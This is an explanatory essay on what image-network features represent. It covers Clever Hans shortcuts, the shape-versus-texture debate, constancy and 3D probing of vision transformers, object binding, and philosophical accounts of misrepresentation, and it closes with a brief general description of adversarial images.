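The best-known case of such a separation is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts Pfungst's explanation that Hans was reading subtle cues in the questioner's posture, so he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The name is now used in machine learning, where the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) applies it to models that rely on shortcuts, or unintended cues in the training data, instead of the relevant features.

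Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a classifier that recognised horses partly by a line of text. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from a score f(x) and divides it among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score:

Σ R_p = f(x)

In some horse photographs, most of the relevance fell on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection had such a tag. Cutting the tag out considerably weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

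This classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that doesn't use a neural network. The deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues trained for comparison relied mainly on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. Other networks may rely more on the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a different network, VGG16, on the same collection and found high relevance on the watermark in a horse photograph. But a relevance map is weaker evidence than the Ferrari test, because it doesn't show what the network would do if the watermark appeared without a horse.

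The comparison network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders, usually with a uniform blue for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting relevance maps one by one. The researchers found it only when they automatically grouped the maps for a whole category and saw that the aeroplane maps formed distinct clusters.

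Such shortcuts go undetected in test scores because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also describes a system that recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails, and would fail to recognise a sailing boat on a trailer.

### Separating the cue from the object

The general test is to vary the object and the cue independently and see which one changes the feature's activation. For example, images can show a horse or a car, each with or without a tag, which makes four kinds of image. The table gives the activations of three imaginary units for each kind.

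| Image | Unit that follows the horse | Unit that follows the tag | Unit that uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Horse without tag | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Car with tag | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Car without tag | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a collection contains only tagged horses and untagged cars, the three units are indistinguishable. They differ only in the other two rows. The last unit responds to both the horse and the tag, but more to the tag. Replacing the car with a horse raises its activation by 4 with or without the tag, and adding the tag raises it by 6 with either object.

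A unit that responds to the tag could still represent horses on Millikan's theory, because responding to the tag helped in training only when the picture contained a horse. On Neander's theory, it represents the tag. The test shows what the feature responds to, but deciding what it represents requires a theory of content. The test still affects how plausible "horse" is as an explanation of the network's behaviour, since an engineer who knows about the tag can predict the network's response to the Ferrari and one who knows only about the horses can't.

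The test also depends on changing one thing at a time. Cutting out a tag doesn't change the horse, but separating the horse from its coat is much harder, and researchers have disagreed for years about how to do it.

### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture. They defined a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. Skin and fur fit this definition, and so does a large pile of bottles, although a single bottle has a shape.

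The first tests used silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these, but that could have been because they had trained only on photographs. The group therefore used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images that looked more like photographs. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons for categories such as cat, elephant and bottle. ResNet-50 gave the elephant-skinned cat a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

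Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, these are the shares that matched the shape:

| Observer | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

A network might favour texture because small patches of an image are often enough to reduce the training error. A modified ResNet-50 whose units could see no more than 9 by 9 pixels at a time still had the right ImageNet category among its top five answers for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a guide to the category. On these images, the restricted network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them gave shape-based answers 81% of the time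 in the cue-conflict test, so the preference for texture came from the training images and wasn't fixed by the architecture.

An elephant's skin, unlike a source tag, is part of the elephant, so a network that relies on it isn't exploiting an accident of how the images were collected. For some tasks, texture is more useful than shape. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary network with one whose filters cover a wider area, which makes it rely more on shape. They retrained only the last layer of each. The shape-biased network did better on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much worse on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). Many breeds have similar outlines, so a network that ignored their coats would discard information about the dogs themselves.

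### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the result for three reasons. The repainted images keep colours and pieces of outline from the texture image, so an answer that matches the "texture" may be a response to those colours or outlines. The texture also covers the background, so it fills a larger area than the shape. Finally, the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

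They also object to using images with conflicting cues to infer which cue a network relies on. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue when two disagree and still depend on the other in ordinary photographs. Their test removes one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people classified the same images the networks did, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

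These are the accuracies that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original images:

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
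| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks rely mainly on local shape. A better training procedure more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 retained when local shape was suppressed, although EfficientNet still depended heavily on it. The results for CLIP, which learned from captions, were closest to people's. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline.

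The evidence for local shape is strong, but the evidence against texture is weaker than the table suggests, because the filter is a weaker intervention than the shuffle. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves only 18% of its shape. Losing a fifth of accuracy is substantial when half the texture remains. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them and that shuffling adds artificial edges. But they also report similar patterns in wider tests with Gaussian blur, which can remove more texture but also damages shape.

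The two groups also draw the line between shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a pile of bottles as a texture, but a network may recognise it by the shape of each bottle, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that recognises objects from small pieces and relies less than people do on their arrangement. "Horse parts" may describe a horse unit in such a network better than "horse" or "horse-like coat".

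A third test supports the criticism of cue conflict but measures something else. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that when convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. The ratio of shape to texture answers shows little about how well a network uses either cue, because a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same ratio as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

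Kim and colleagues made 6,000 images that each show a shape or a texture alone, and scored a network by the rank r of the correct category among all its answers:

sensitivity = average of 1/r

First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the texture and shape scores. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the shapes came from categories chosen because people recognise them by shape, such as hourglasses, and the textures came from different categories that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The result therefore shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue when it appears alone, but not which one it would use for a horse, where both are available.

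### Texture in networks and in human perception

Style transfer has a further problem, which is that it takes its notion of texture from a network. It describes a texture by a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ_m F_im F_jm

Here F_im is the activation of channel i at position m. Summing over positions discards location and keeps only which channels are active together. If fur activates one channel that responds to thin lines and another that responds to brown, the entry for that pair is large no matter where in the image the fur appears.

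De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), tested whether Gram matrices group textures as people do. They used 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 classes with names such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven". For 12 convolutional networks, they computed Gram matrices at five depths and used an algorithm to divide the images into 47 clusters by the similarity of their matrices. Perfect agreement with the human classes would give log₂ 47 ≈ 5.5 bits of mutual information, and the best result was about 2.7 bits. Networks that better predicted brain activity and human behaviour in object recognition did no better on textures, though 12 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

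The networks may hold more information about human texture classes than this figure suggests, because a Gram matrix is a summary that researchers compute from a layer, and later layers don't have to use it. The result still matters for the cue-conflict experiment, because if two surfaces can have similar Gram matrices but look different to people, giving an image of a cat an elephant's Gram matrix doesn't guarantee that people will see elephant skin. Kim and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they had people name the textures in cue-conflict images. Agreement was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

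### Boge's concept proxies

A network that recognises horses from pieces of horse, or boundaries from changes in detail, seems to lack the human concept, but its success isn't luck. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, the philosopher Boge (2024) calls what such a network has a functional concept proxy. This is something in the network that has the same causal roles as a concept in every task from some set T, but lacks them in at least one task outside T. Boge compares it to a person who votes on someone's behalf at a meeting but doesn't take over the rest of their job.

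Boge sets a modest standard for real concepts. They must be fairly stable, open to revision, able to combine with other concepts, and usable when the thing itself is absent. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat may meet this standard, because it applies different concepts to the same individual. Networks learn to reduce one fixed measure of error, and Boge thinks this aim is too narrow to produce the kind of concepts that can gain new connections as a person learns more.

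Boge's evidence that networks have proxies comes from interventions, such as removing the tree units from a picture-generating network. In a particle physics experiment similar to Burgert and colleagues' removal of visual cues, a network learned to detect a new particle in simulated collisions from data that did not list the particle's mass directly. When researchers removed the information about mass from the data, the network did no better than chance in one version of the simulation. It had evidently relied on mass, but Boge thinks it implausible that it had the physicist's concept of mass, because it had no concept of a particle or a collision to connect mass to.

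He bases his claim that these are only proxies on the networks' mistakes. Some units in the picture-generating network produced greyish-violet smudges in its bedrooms. He argues that if the network connects beds with smudges as readily as with pillows, it has learned which pixels go together, not what a bed is. He also cites imperceptible changes to an image that alter a network's answer.

The smudges are a weak argument, because researchers improved the pictures by switching off the units responsible, which suggests that those units were separate from the ones used to draw beds. Boge's requirement that concepts combine freely is more convincing, because a classifier's horse unit may only raise and lower a few scores. That is a reason to deny that the unit is a concept, but a state can represent horses without being a concept. On most theories, a frog's visual state represents something,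 although few people would say the frog has a concept of food.

Boge's definition is deliberately permissive. An automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", though its designers put it there. The source tag could also count as the basis of a proxy for "horse", as long as T includes only photographs in which tags go with horses. Boge accepts that proxies can be misguided. He is more concerned about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem, in which a network succeeds by using a property that generalises but for which people have no concept. The high-low frequency detectors are a mild version, since researchers could understand them once they found them.

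The important difference between proxies is therefore the size of T, which researchers can measure by separating cues from objects. A proxy for "horse" based on the source tag fails when the tag is missing. One based on local shape still works when the horse is on sand, has no rider or is an unusual colour, but it may also respond to a picture in which the head, legs and tail are in the wrong places. Researchers can't keep removing cues indefinitely, because without the coat, outline and parts there is no visible horse for the unit to respond to.

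## Depth, viewpoint and which patches belong to one object

When a horse turns or walks away from a camera, its outline and visible parts change in the image, but the horse keeps its size and shape. A feature that tracks the horse must keep tracking it despite these changes. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge made this ability the starting point of perception.

### Burge's criterion

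Many different scenes can produce the same pattern of light at the eye. In a photograph, an object's height in pixels is roughly

h = fH/Z

where H is its real height, Z is its distance from the camera and f is a constant of the camera. If f is 1,000 pixels, a horse 1.6 metres tall takes up 200 pixels at 8 metres and 100 pixels at 16 metres. A plastic horse 0.8 metres tall also takes up 100 pixels at 8 metres. The height in pixels therefore doesn't reveal whether the picture shows a distant horse or a nearby model.

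People can usually tell the difference because their visual system also uses cues to distance, an ability called size constancy. A constancy is a capacity to represent a thing or property as the same even though the stimulation it causes varies widely. Shape constancy does this across changes of viewing angle, and colour constancy across changes of lighting. According to a review of Burge's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers constancies sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. An amoeba's sensitivity to light, by contrast, only registers stimulation, and biologists can explain it without asking whether the amoeba has got anything right.

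Burge also rejects Millikan's and Dretske's view that accuracy is a matter of biological function. A predator detector that fires too often might make an animal fitter, because the extra running makes the animal stronger, but firing when no predator is there would still be an error.

This criterion is attractive for image networks because researchers can look for constancies without knowing how a network was trained. But even if the horse unit met the criterion, it would not be a perception of a horse. Burge treats perceptual states as states of a whole organism, and he thinks that vision alone represents only a few attributes, such as shape and colour. Representing something as a piano or a teacup takes further capacities, so the unit would at best represent a horse-like shape.

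One could also object that a constancy may be a response to a pattern in the stimulation. Suppose a white surface reflects 60% of the light that falls on it and a grey one beside it reflects 30%. If 100 units of light fall on each, they send 60 and 30 to the camera, and when a cloud halves the light, they send 30 and 15. A unit that computes the ratio gives 2 both times. It passes a test for constancy, but the ratio is as much a property of the image as of the surfaces, so the distality problem returns.

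A defender of Burge can point to cases in which the ratio does not match the surfaces. If a shadow halves the light on the grey surface alone, the ratio becomes 4. The unit's response is then an error if it represents the surfaces, but not if it represents the ratio. However, the ratio explains the response equally well with or without the shadow, so constancy makes it more plausible that the unit represents the surfaces but does not prove it.

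### Constancy and invariance

A unit can also stay the same because it has lost the information that changed. Here are three imaginary units and their activations for the scenes above:

| Scene | Unit that follows height in the image | Invariant horse unit | Unit that follows real height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse at 8 metres | 200 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Same horse at 16 metres | 100 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Plastic model at 8 metres | 100 | 10 | 0.8 |

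The activations of the invariant unit and the unit for real height both stay the same when the horse walks away. Only the unit for real height has size constancy, because it also distinguishes the horse from the smaller model, which requires using cues to distance. The invariant unit's activation does not depend on size at all. A unit could become invariant to viewpoint in a similarly simple way, by taking the larger of the activations of two detectors, one for horses seen from the front and one for horses seen from the side. The network would not need to relate the two views to a single solid shape.

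A chair seen from the front looks little like the same chair seen from above. Computer vision researchers call size, position and rotation "nuisance variables" because they alter the image without altering the category. The philosopher Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that convolutional networks succeed by transforming their input to remove this variation. Pooling, for example, makes a network's response depend less on where a pattern appears. If a filter's activations at four neighbouring positions are (0, 7, 0, 0), max-pooling keeps the 7, and it still keeps 7 if the pattern moves one place and the activations become (0, 0, 7, 0).

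Over many layers, different views of chairs end up close together in activation space and away from views of tables. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscience, in which the categories start out like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball and each layer helps unfold them. He calls this process transformational abstraction and uses it to defend a much-mocked passage by John Locke, which says that the general idea of a triangle must be equilateral, scalene and so on, "all and none of these at once". No picture could fit that description, but a region of activation space can, because it can include triangles of every kind without being a picture of any of them.

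Pooling is designed to produce invariance. Whether a network also achieves constancy depends on whether it retains the object's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the camera. Buckner suggests that if a network retained each example's exact location within the region for its category, it could run the transformations in reverse and recover the original pose. The pooled 7 can't be reversed because it could have come from any of the four positions. But a layer may preserve information that a single unit discards. For instance, InceptionV1's curve detectors each tolerate changes of colour and brightness, while the family as a whole records the curve's orientation.

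### Lopes on blends of similarity

In *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?* (2023), Lopes accepts this description of convolutional networks and concludes that they cannot represent objects. His first argument comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another, so anyone who groups things by similarity has to specify the respect. If they have only similarity to work with, they must specify the respect by pointing to further similarities, which raise the same question again without end. If they instead name the colour red, they presuppose the general idea that the grouping was meant to explain. Fodor similarly argued that the notion of similar content presupposes that of identical content.

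The second argument concerns objects and comes from Quine. Someone who can only recognise similarity might notice that there is more horse in the field than before, much as one notices more water in a bucket. They could not yet ask whether this is yesterday's horse or another one. Quine called what they recognise a "half-entity". To represent objects, they need ways to express identity, negation, plurals and quantities such as "every". Lopes holds that a network trained on similarities has no way to express these. He proposes adding a separate system of symbols, a language of thought, which the network's statistical learning would activate.

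The regress seems less serious for a network than for a theory of how people form ideas. If a direction d separates red images from others, two images are alike in this respect when d·a is similar for both, where a is the activation vector. The weights fix d, and the network can compute d·a without comparing the images with earlier ones. This doesn't explain what makes the direction stand for red, but most theories of content explain that by causes or functions, not similarity. Lopes could reply that because d·a varies by degrees, the direction still stands only for something red-like. Buckner doesn't claim to explain concepts that have objective standards of correctness, which are the kind Lopes has in mind.

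The argument about objects is harder to answer. Burge would reject it because he thinks Quine demands too much. Infants and many animals can pick out a particular thing by sight without general principles for counting or reidentifying things. But even by Burge's lower standard, a system that sees individual horses must have some way to tell a horse from a similar one beside it, and researchers can test whether a network can do this.

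### Reading depth and orientation, and matching points

To find out whether a layer contains information about space, researchers train a probe on the activation vectors of an image's patches. For depth, the probe predicts the distance from the camera to the surface visible at each pixel. For surface orientation, it predicts the normal n, a vector of length one at right angles to the surface. If the prediction is n̂, also of length one, the error is the angle between them:

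error = arccos(n · n̂)

Such probes usually predict the normal relative to the camera, so the normal of a wall changes when the camera turns. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan, 2025) uses a harder task, in which the probe receives several views of an object and must predict every normal relative to the first camera. Each part of the surface therefore keeps the same correct normal in all the views, which makes the task close to a test of shape constancy. With features from the vision transformer DINOv2, only 43.4% of the predicted normals were within 30 degrees of the correct direction.

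A second test asks whether a point on an object has a similar activation vector in different views, and it needs no trained probe. The researchers take the vector F₁(x) at a point x in one image and find the location in a second image whose vector is most similar:

û = arg max cos(F₁(x), F₂(u)), over all locations u

A 3D reconstruction of the scene supplies the correct location, and the error is the normalised distance between that location and û. Segre and colleagues measured it on indoor scenes and on a mixture of eight other collections:

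| Network | Error, indoor scenes | Error, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.103 | 0.130 |
| DINOv2 | 0.103 | 0.140 |
| CLIP | 0.151 | 0.194 |
| SAM (trained to outline objects) | 0.185 | 0.183 |
| DINOv2, adapted to several views | 0.025 | 0.078 |

DINOv3, released in August 2025, did no better than DINOv2 indoors and slightly better elsewhere. This advantage may come from model size, because the researchers used a larger version of DINOv3 than of DINOv2.

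DINOv2's matches drifted away from the correct point as the angle between the views increased. A plausible reason is that it is trained to give matching outputs for differently cropped or altered versions of one photograph, which all show the object from the same viewpoint. A network can also recognise horses without distinguishing the left foreleg from the right one.

The last row of the table comes from a version of DINOv2 with extra layers that let patches from different views exchange information. Segre and colleagues trained it on pairs of matching points and also gave it the camera positions. Its matching error hardly rose with the angle, and 69.3% of its normals were within 30 degrees. The camera positions may account for part of the improvement in the normals, since they help to relate each view to the first. Training DINOv2 on matching points without the extra layers or camera positions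 still reduced the indoor matching error from 0.103 to 0.035, so a network that processes each image alone can learn much of this consistency if it is trained to match points.

As matching improved, ImageNet accuracy, measured by comparing each image's features with those of labelled examples, fell from 62.5% to 58.0%. When the researchers removed the part of the training that kept the features close to the original ones, matching improved further, but the features lost nearly all similarity to DINOv2's. There is evidently some trade-off between features that suit categories and features that identify points in space.

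### When consistency and 3D structure come apart

A layer's features can match the same point in two views without encoding where the point is. A layer that gave every point on a horse its own label, 1 for the left ear, 2 for the right ear and so on, would match points perfectly, but the labels would contain no information about distance. Conversely, a layer that recorded only each point's position relative to the camera would contain the 3D structure of the visible surface, but it would match points poorly because its vectors would change whenever the camera moved.

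Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, found a milder version of this split in real networks. Their probe, a small transformer, receives frozen features for four frames of a video. It predicts the depth in each frame, the camera's position and direction, and the location of every visible point in the coordinates of the first frame. These are the errors on videos of large, cluttered scenes, with the point errors multiplied by ten:

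| Network | Training | Depth error | Point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Single images | 0.534 | 2.814 |
| V-JEPA | Videos, without labels | 0.613 | 1.576 |
| WAN2.1-14B | Generating videos | 0.323 | 1.051 |
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 0.514 | 1.379 |

The probe recovered depth more accurately from DINOv2 than from V-JEPA, but with DINOv2 it made much larger errors when placing the points in a common space. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the probe has to relate the frames to each other. The video networks can combine information across frames first. WAN2.1-14B did better than Fast3R here, although it was trained without 3D data. Fast3R did slightly better on videos of single objects, which resemble its training data.

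Huang and colleagues then compared the point errors with a matching test on the videos of single objects. DINOv2 matched points across frames better than V-JEPA did, even though its features revealed less about the overall 3D structure. Video generators with lower 3D errors also tended to match points better, but as a group they matched points less well than other networks with similar 3D errors. The researchers suggest this may be because reading features from a video generator involves adding noise to its input, and because features of video networks may record local motion, which can differ from frame to frame for the same point.

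Huang and colleagues compared DINOv2 with video networks, while Segre and colleagues compared it with a network trained specifically to match points, so its good matching here is consistent with the drift.

Both tests are relevant to Burge's criterion. Matching shows whether the activation vector for one point on the object stays the same, as constancy requires, but the invariant horse unit's activation also stays the same. The 3D probe shows whether the layer retains enough information to recover distance and position. A network could do well on both tests and still lack size constancy if its later layers never combined the two kinds of information.

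### Which patches belong together

A horse in a photograph covers many patches, and a network that represents it as one object must somehow link them. Cognitive scientists call this object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues tested for it in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), using a probe that takes the activation vectors of two patches and predicts whether the patches belong to the same object, a relation they call IsSameObject.

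A linear probe is unsuitable for determining which patches belong to one object. For example, a layer might mark every patch of one horse with +1 and every patch of a second horse with −1.

| Pair of patches | Marks | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the first horse | +1, +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both on the second horse | −1, −1 | −2 | 1 |
| One on each | +1, −1 | 0 | −1 |

No single cut-off separates a sum of 0 from sums of both 2 and −2, but the product is positive exactly when the patches belong together. Li and colleagues therefore used a probe that multiplies parts of the two vectors x and y:

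p = σ(xᵀMy + b)

Here M is a learned matrix and p is the predicted probability that the patches belong to one object. Self-attention also compares patches by multiplying parts of their vectors, so a later layer could in principle use the same information.

Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. These are the best results for large vision transformers with different kinds of training:

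| Network | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Matching altered versions of an image | 90.2% |
| Classifier | ImageNet labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Captions | 82.9% |
| Masked autoencoder | Reconstructing hidden patches | 76.3% |

The masked autoencoder (not a sparse autoencoder) did only slightly better than the constant answer. This fits poorly with the earlier argument that training on hidden patches should favour features for horse-shaped bodies. Perhaps colour and texture are usually enough to fill in a patch, or perhaps the network stores the grouping in a form that this probe can't detect. The other results suggest that binding depends on training and not just on architecture.

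The probe for DINOv2 did better than one that first assigned each patch to a category and then checked whether the categories agreed, so it was comparing more than categories. Li and colleagues also made a picture containing two identical red cars, a similar red car and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers, it increasingly separated the individual cars, and in later layers it grouped all the cars together. Two identical cars differ only in where they are, so the middle layers must have used position. Information about position became harder to read in later layers. As with pose, the last layers seem to lose detail about individual objects that isn't needed to tell categories apart.

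To test whether the network uses the grouping, the researchers used the trained probe to isolate the part of each patch's vector that encodes the grouping, and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They then retrained a small network to outline objects from the altered vectors. Its score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and its score for labelling regions by category fell from 44.1% to 39.2%. The error that DINOv2's own training minimises rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced this part of each patch's vector with its average across the object, the score for outlining individual objects rose to 37.0%.

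The effect of shuffling is better evidence that the network uses binding information than the probe's accuracy is, but shuffling also disturbs anything else stored in the same directions, such as position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume binding can be cleanly separated from other information, and that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks. Attention weights correlated only weakly with the probe's scores, at 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers.

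### The limits of binding

An accuracy of 90% can hide systematic failures, because two patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer depends on the distance between them. For patches on the same large object in DINOv3, the average probability that the probe gave to "same object" was:

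| Distance in patches | 0–3 | 3–6 | 6–10 | 10–15 | 15–22 | 22–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The curves for smaller objects were almost the same, so the decline depends mainly on distance and not on the size of the object. It roughly follows

P(d) = ae^(−d/λ) + c

where λ sets how fast the signal fades and c is the level at which it settles. On a second collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. At a distance of ten patches, the fading part is down to about 16% of its initial value. CLIP showed a similar decline, while the signal in a masked autoencoder was close to chance from the start.

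Singal concedes that some decline is expected, because neighbouring patches have similar features anyway. The size of the drop depended on the type of probe. The more interesting claim is that the remaining level c reflects the object's category, but c is informative only to the extent that distant patches on different objects get a lower probability.

Two failures fit this account. Accuracy for pairs on the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest, which contain more distant pairs. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two objects of different categories. This gap remained when Singal compared pairs at equal distances, so it affects more than close neighbours. It was about twice as large as the gap for a simple measure of similarity between the patches' vectors. Partial occlusion made no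 clear difference when the objects were of similar size.

### What binding means for Lopes's argument

Lopes wrote about convolutional networks with max-pooling, while these experiments used vision transformers. But he objects to any representation built only from similarity, and the same objection can be raised against the activation vectors of transformers.

The probe can separate two identical cars, so the middle layers of DINOv2 contain more than information about which things look alike. But the probe can do this because the cars are in different places, and a system that registered only car-like content and its location could also separate them.

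The decline with distance gives Lopes better support. Belonging to the same object is transitive. If a horse's nose belongs with its neck, and its neck with its tail, then its nose belongs with its tail. Similarity isn't transitive, because many small differences can add up to a large one. The signal behaves like similarity in this way. With a cut-off of 0.55, typical patches five apart count as belonging together all along a large object, but patches 25 apart don't.

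Later layers could repair this by using self-attention to pass information along the chain of links from nose to tail. This works only if the links stop at the edge of the horse. If two horses stand flank to flank, a single mistaken link would join them into one object, and mistakes are more common between objects of the same category. These networks therefore seem to have information that later layers could use to construct individual objects, but the probe results don't establish that they do so.

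A network that reliably separated two visible horses would meet much of Burge's standard for representing them as individuals. Quine's standard also requires a way to represent that a horse is the same one as before, which a pair of patches from one photograph can't test. A video could test this if two similar horses passed behind a barn and came out in a different order. A network that kept track of each horse would then have to rely on something other than position in the frame.

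## Errors and adversarial images: when a feature misrepresents

A feature that tracks a horse as it turns can still fire when no horse is there. Calling that an error assumes a standard that the feature has failed to meet. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth and Petersen (2025) argue that most interpretability methods lack such a standard.

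### A standard for error

They imagine a network that removes noise from pictures. Its horse feature fires for a cow at night, and the network cleans up the picture as though it showed a horse. A researcher who collects the images that excite the feature will find both horses and cows at night, and may conclude that it has several meanings. But the collection would look the same if the feature meant only "horse" and sometimes fired by mistake. This is how the disjunction problem arises in interpretability research. Unit 4e:55 fires for cat faces and car fronts, which look so different that the unit seems better described as having several meanings than as making errors. But that judgement depends on what people find similar, and networks sometimes confuse things that no person would.

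We can always take the standard for error from people. A classifier that labels a raccoon "cat" is wrong because its users want it to find cats. Petersen compares this to a false statement in Wikipedia, which misrepresents something only because people interpret it. He wants an account of how a state can be wrong by its own standard.

One possible remedy is a teleosemantic account, which defines what a feature represents by what training selected it to do. If training optimised a feature to fire for horses, the feature is wrong when it fires for anything else. Researchers would then have to study what training selected for as well as what the trained feature does. johnswentworth isn't sure the account is right, but points out that it allows for error, whereas correlations alone don't.

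In the comments on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one reader objected that past selection may not determine whether a response is an error. If no cow at night appeared in training, nothing ever discouraged the feature from firing for one. The reader suggested using future selection instead, so that the feature malfunctions if later experience would correct the response. This has an odd result for image networks, because later experience can't correct a network whose weights are frozen, so its errors would count as correct responses. A follower of Millikan can answer the objection without appealing to future selection, because firing for a cow at night never contributed to the feature's being selected.

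Another reader rejected functions and proposed that firing for a cow at night is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. An observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. If the observer considers brown fur and black-and-white spots equally likely, the state may mean "horse or cow at night".

A network that fills in hidden patches makes predictions of this kind. Suppose the hidden patch above an animal's ears has a brightness of 0.9 if it contains a pale horn and 0.1 if it doesn't. For horses alone, the best prediction is 0.1. For a mixture of 100 horses and 40 horned cows, the prediction with the smallest squared error is

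(100 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.9) / 140 = 0.33

If the feature leads the network to predict 0.1 for a horned cow, it works as a horse feature and its response to the cow is an error. A prediction near 0.33 would fit "horse or cow at night" better. The test can therefore distinguish between two descriptions that fit the same set of images that activate the feature. It is less useful for a classifier, which predicts only a label, because people decide what the label means and so again set the standard for what counts as an error.

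Predictions also depend on the whole network. Another commenter noted that later layers may correct a feature's errors, so that no false prediction results and it is unclear whether anything went wrong. The same commenter warned that the measurement may be at fault. A sparse autoencoder's cat feature might fire for raccoons because of how the autoencoder was trained, even though the image network distinguishes the two animals.

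### Why tiny changes are enough

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In the best-known example, an alteration that people can't see changes the network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". Attackers find such alterations much as researchers make feature visualizations, by using backpropagation to adjust the pixels, but attackers start from a photograph instead of noise and keep each pixel value within a small distance of the original.

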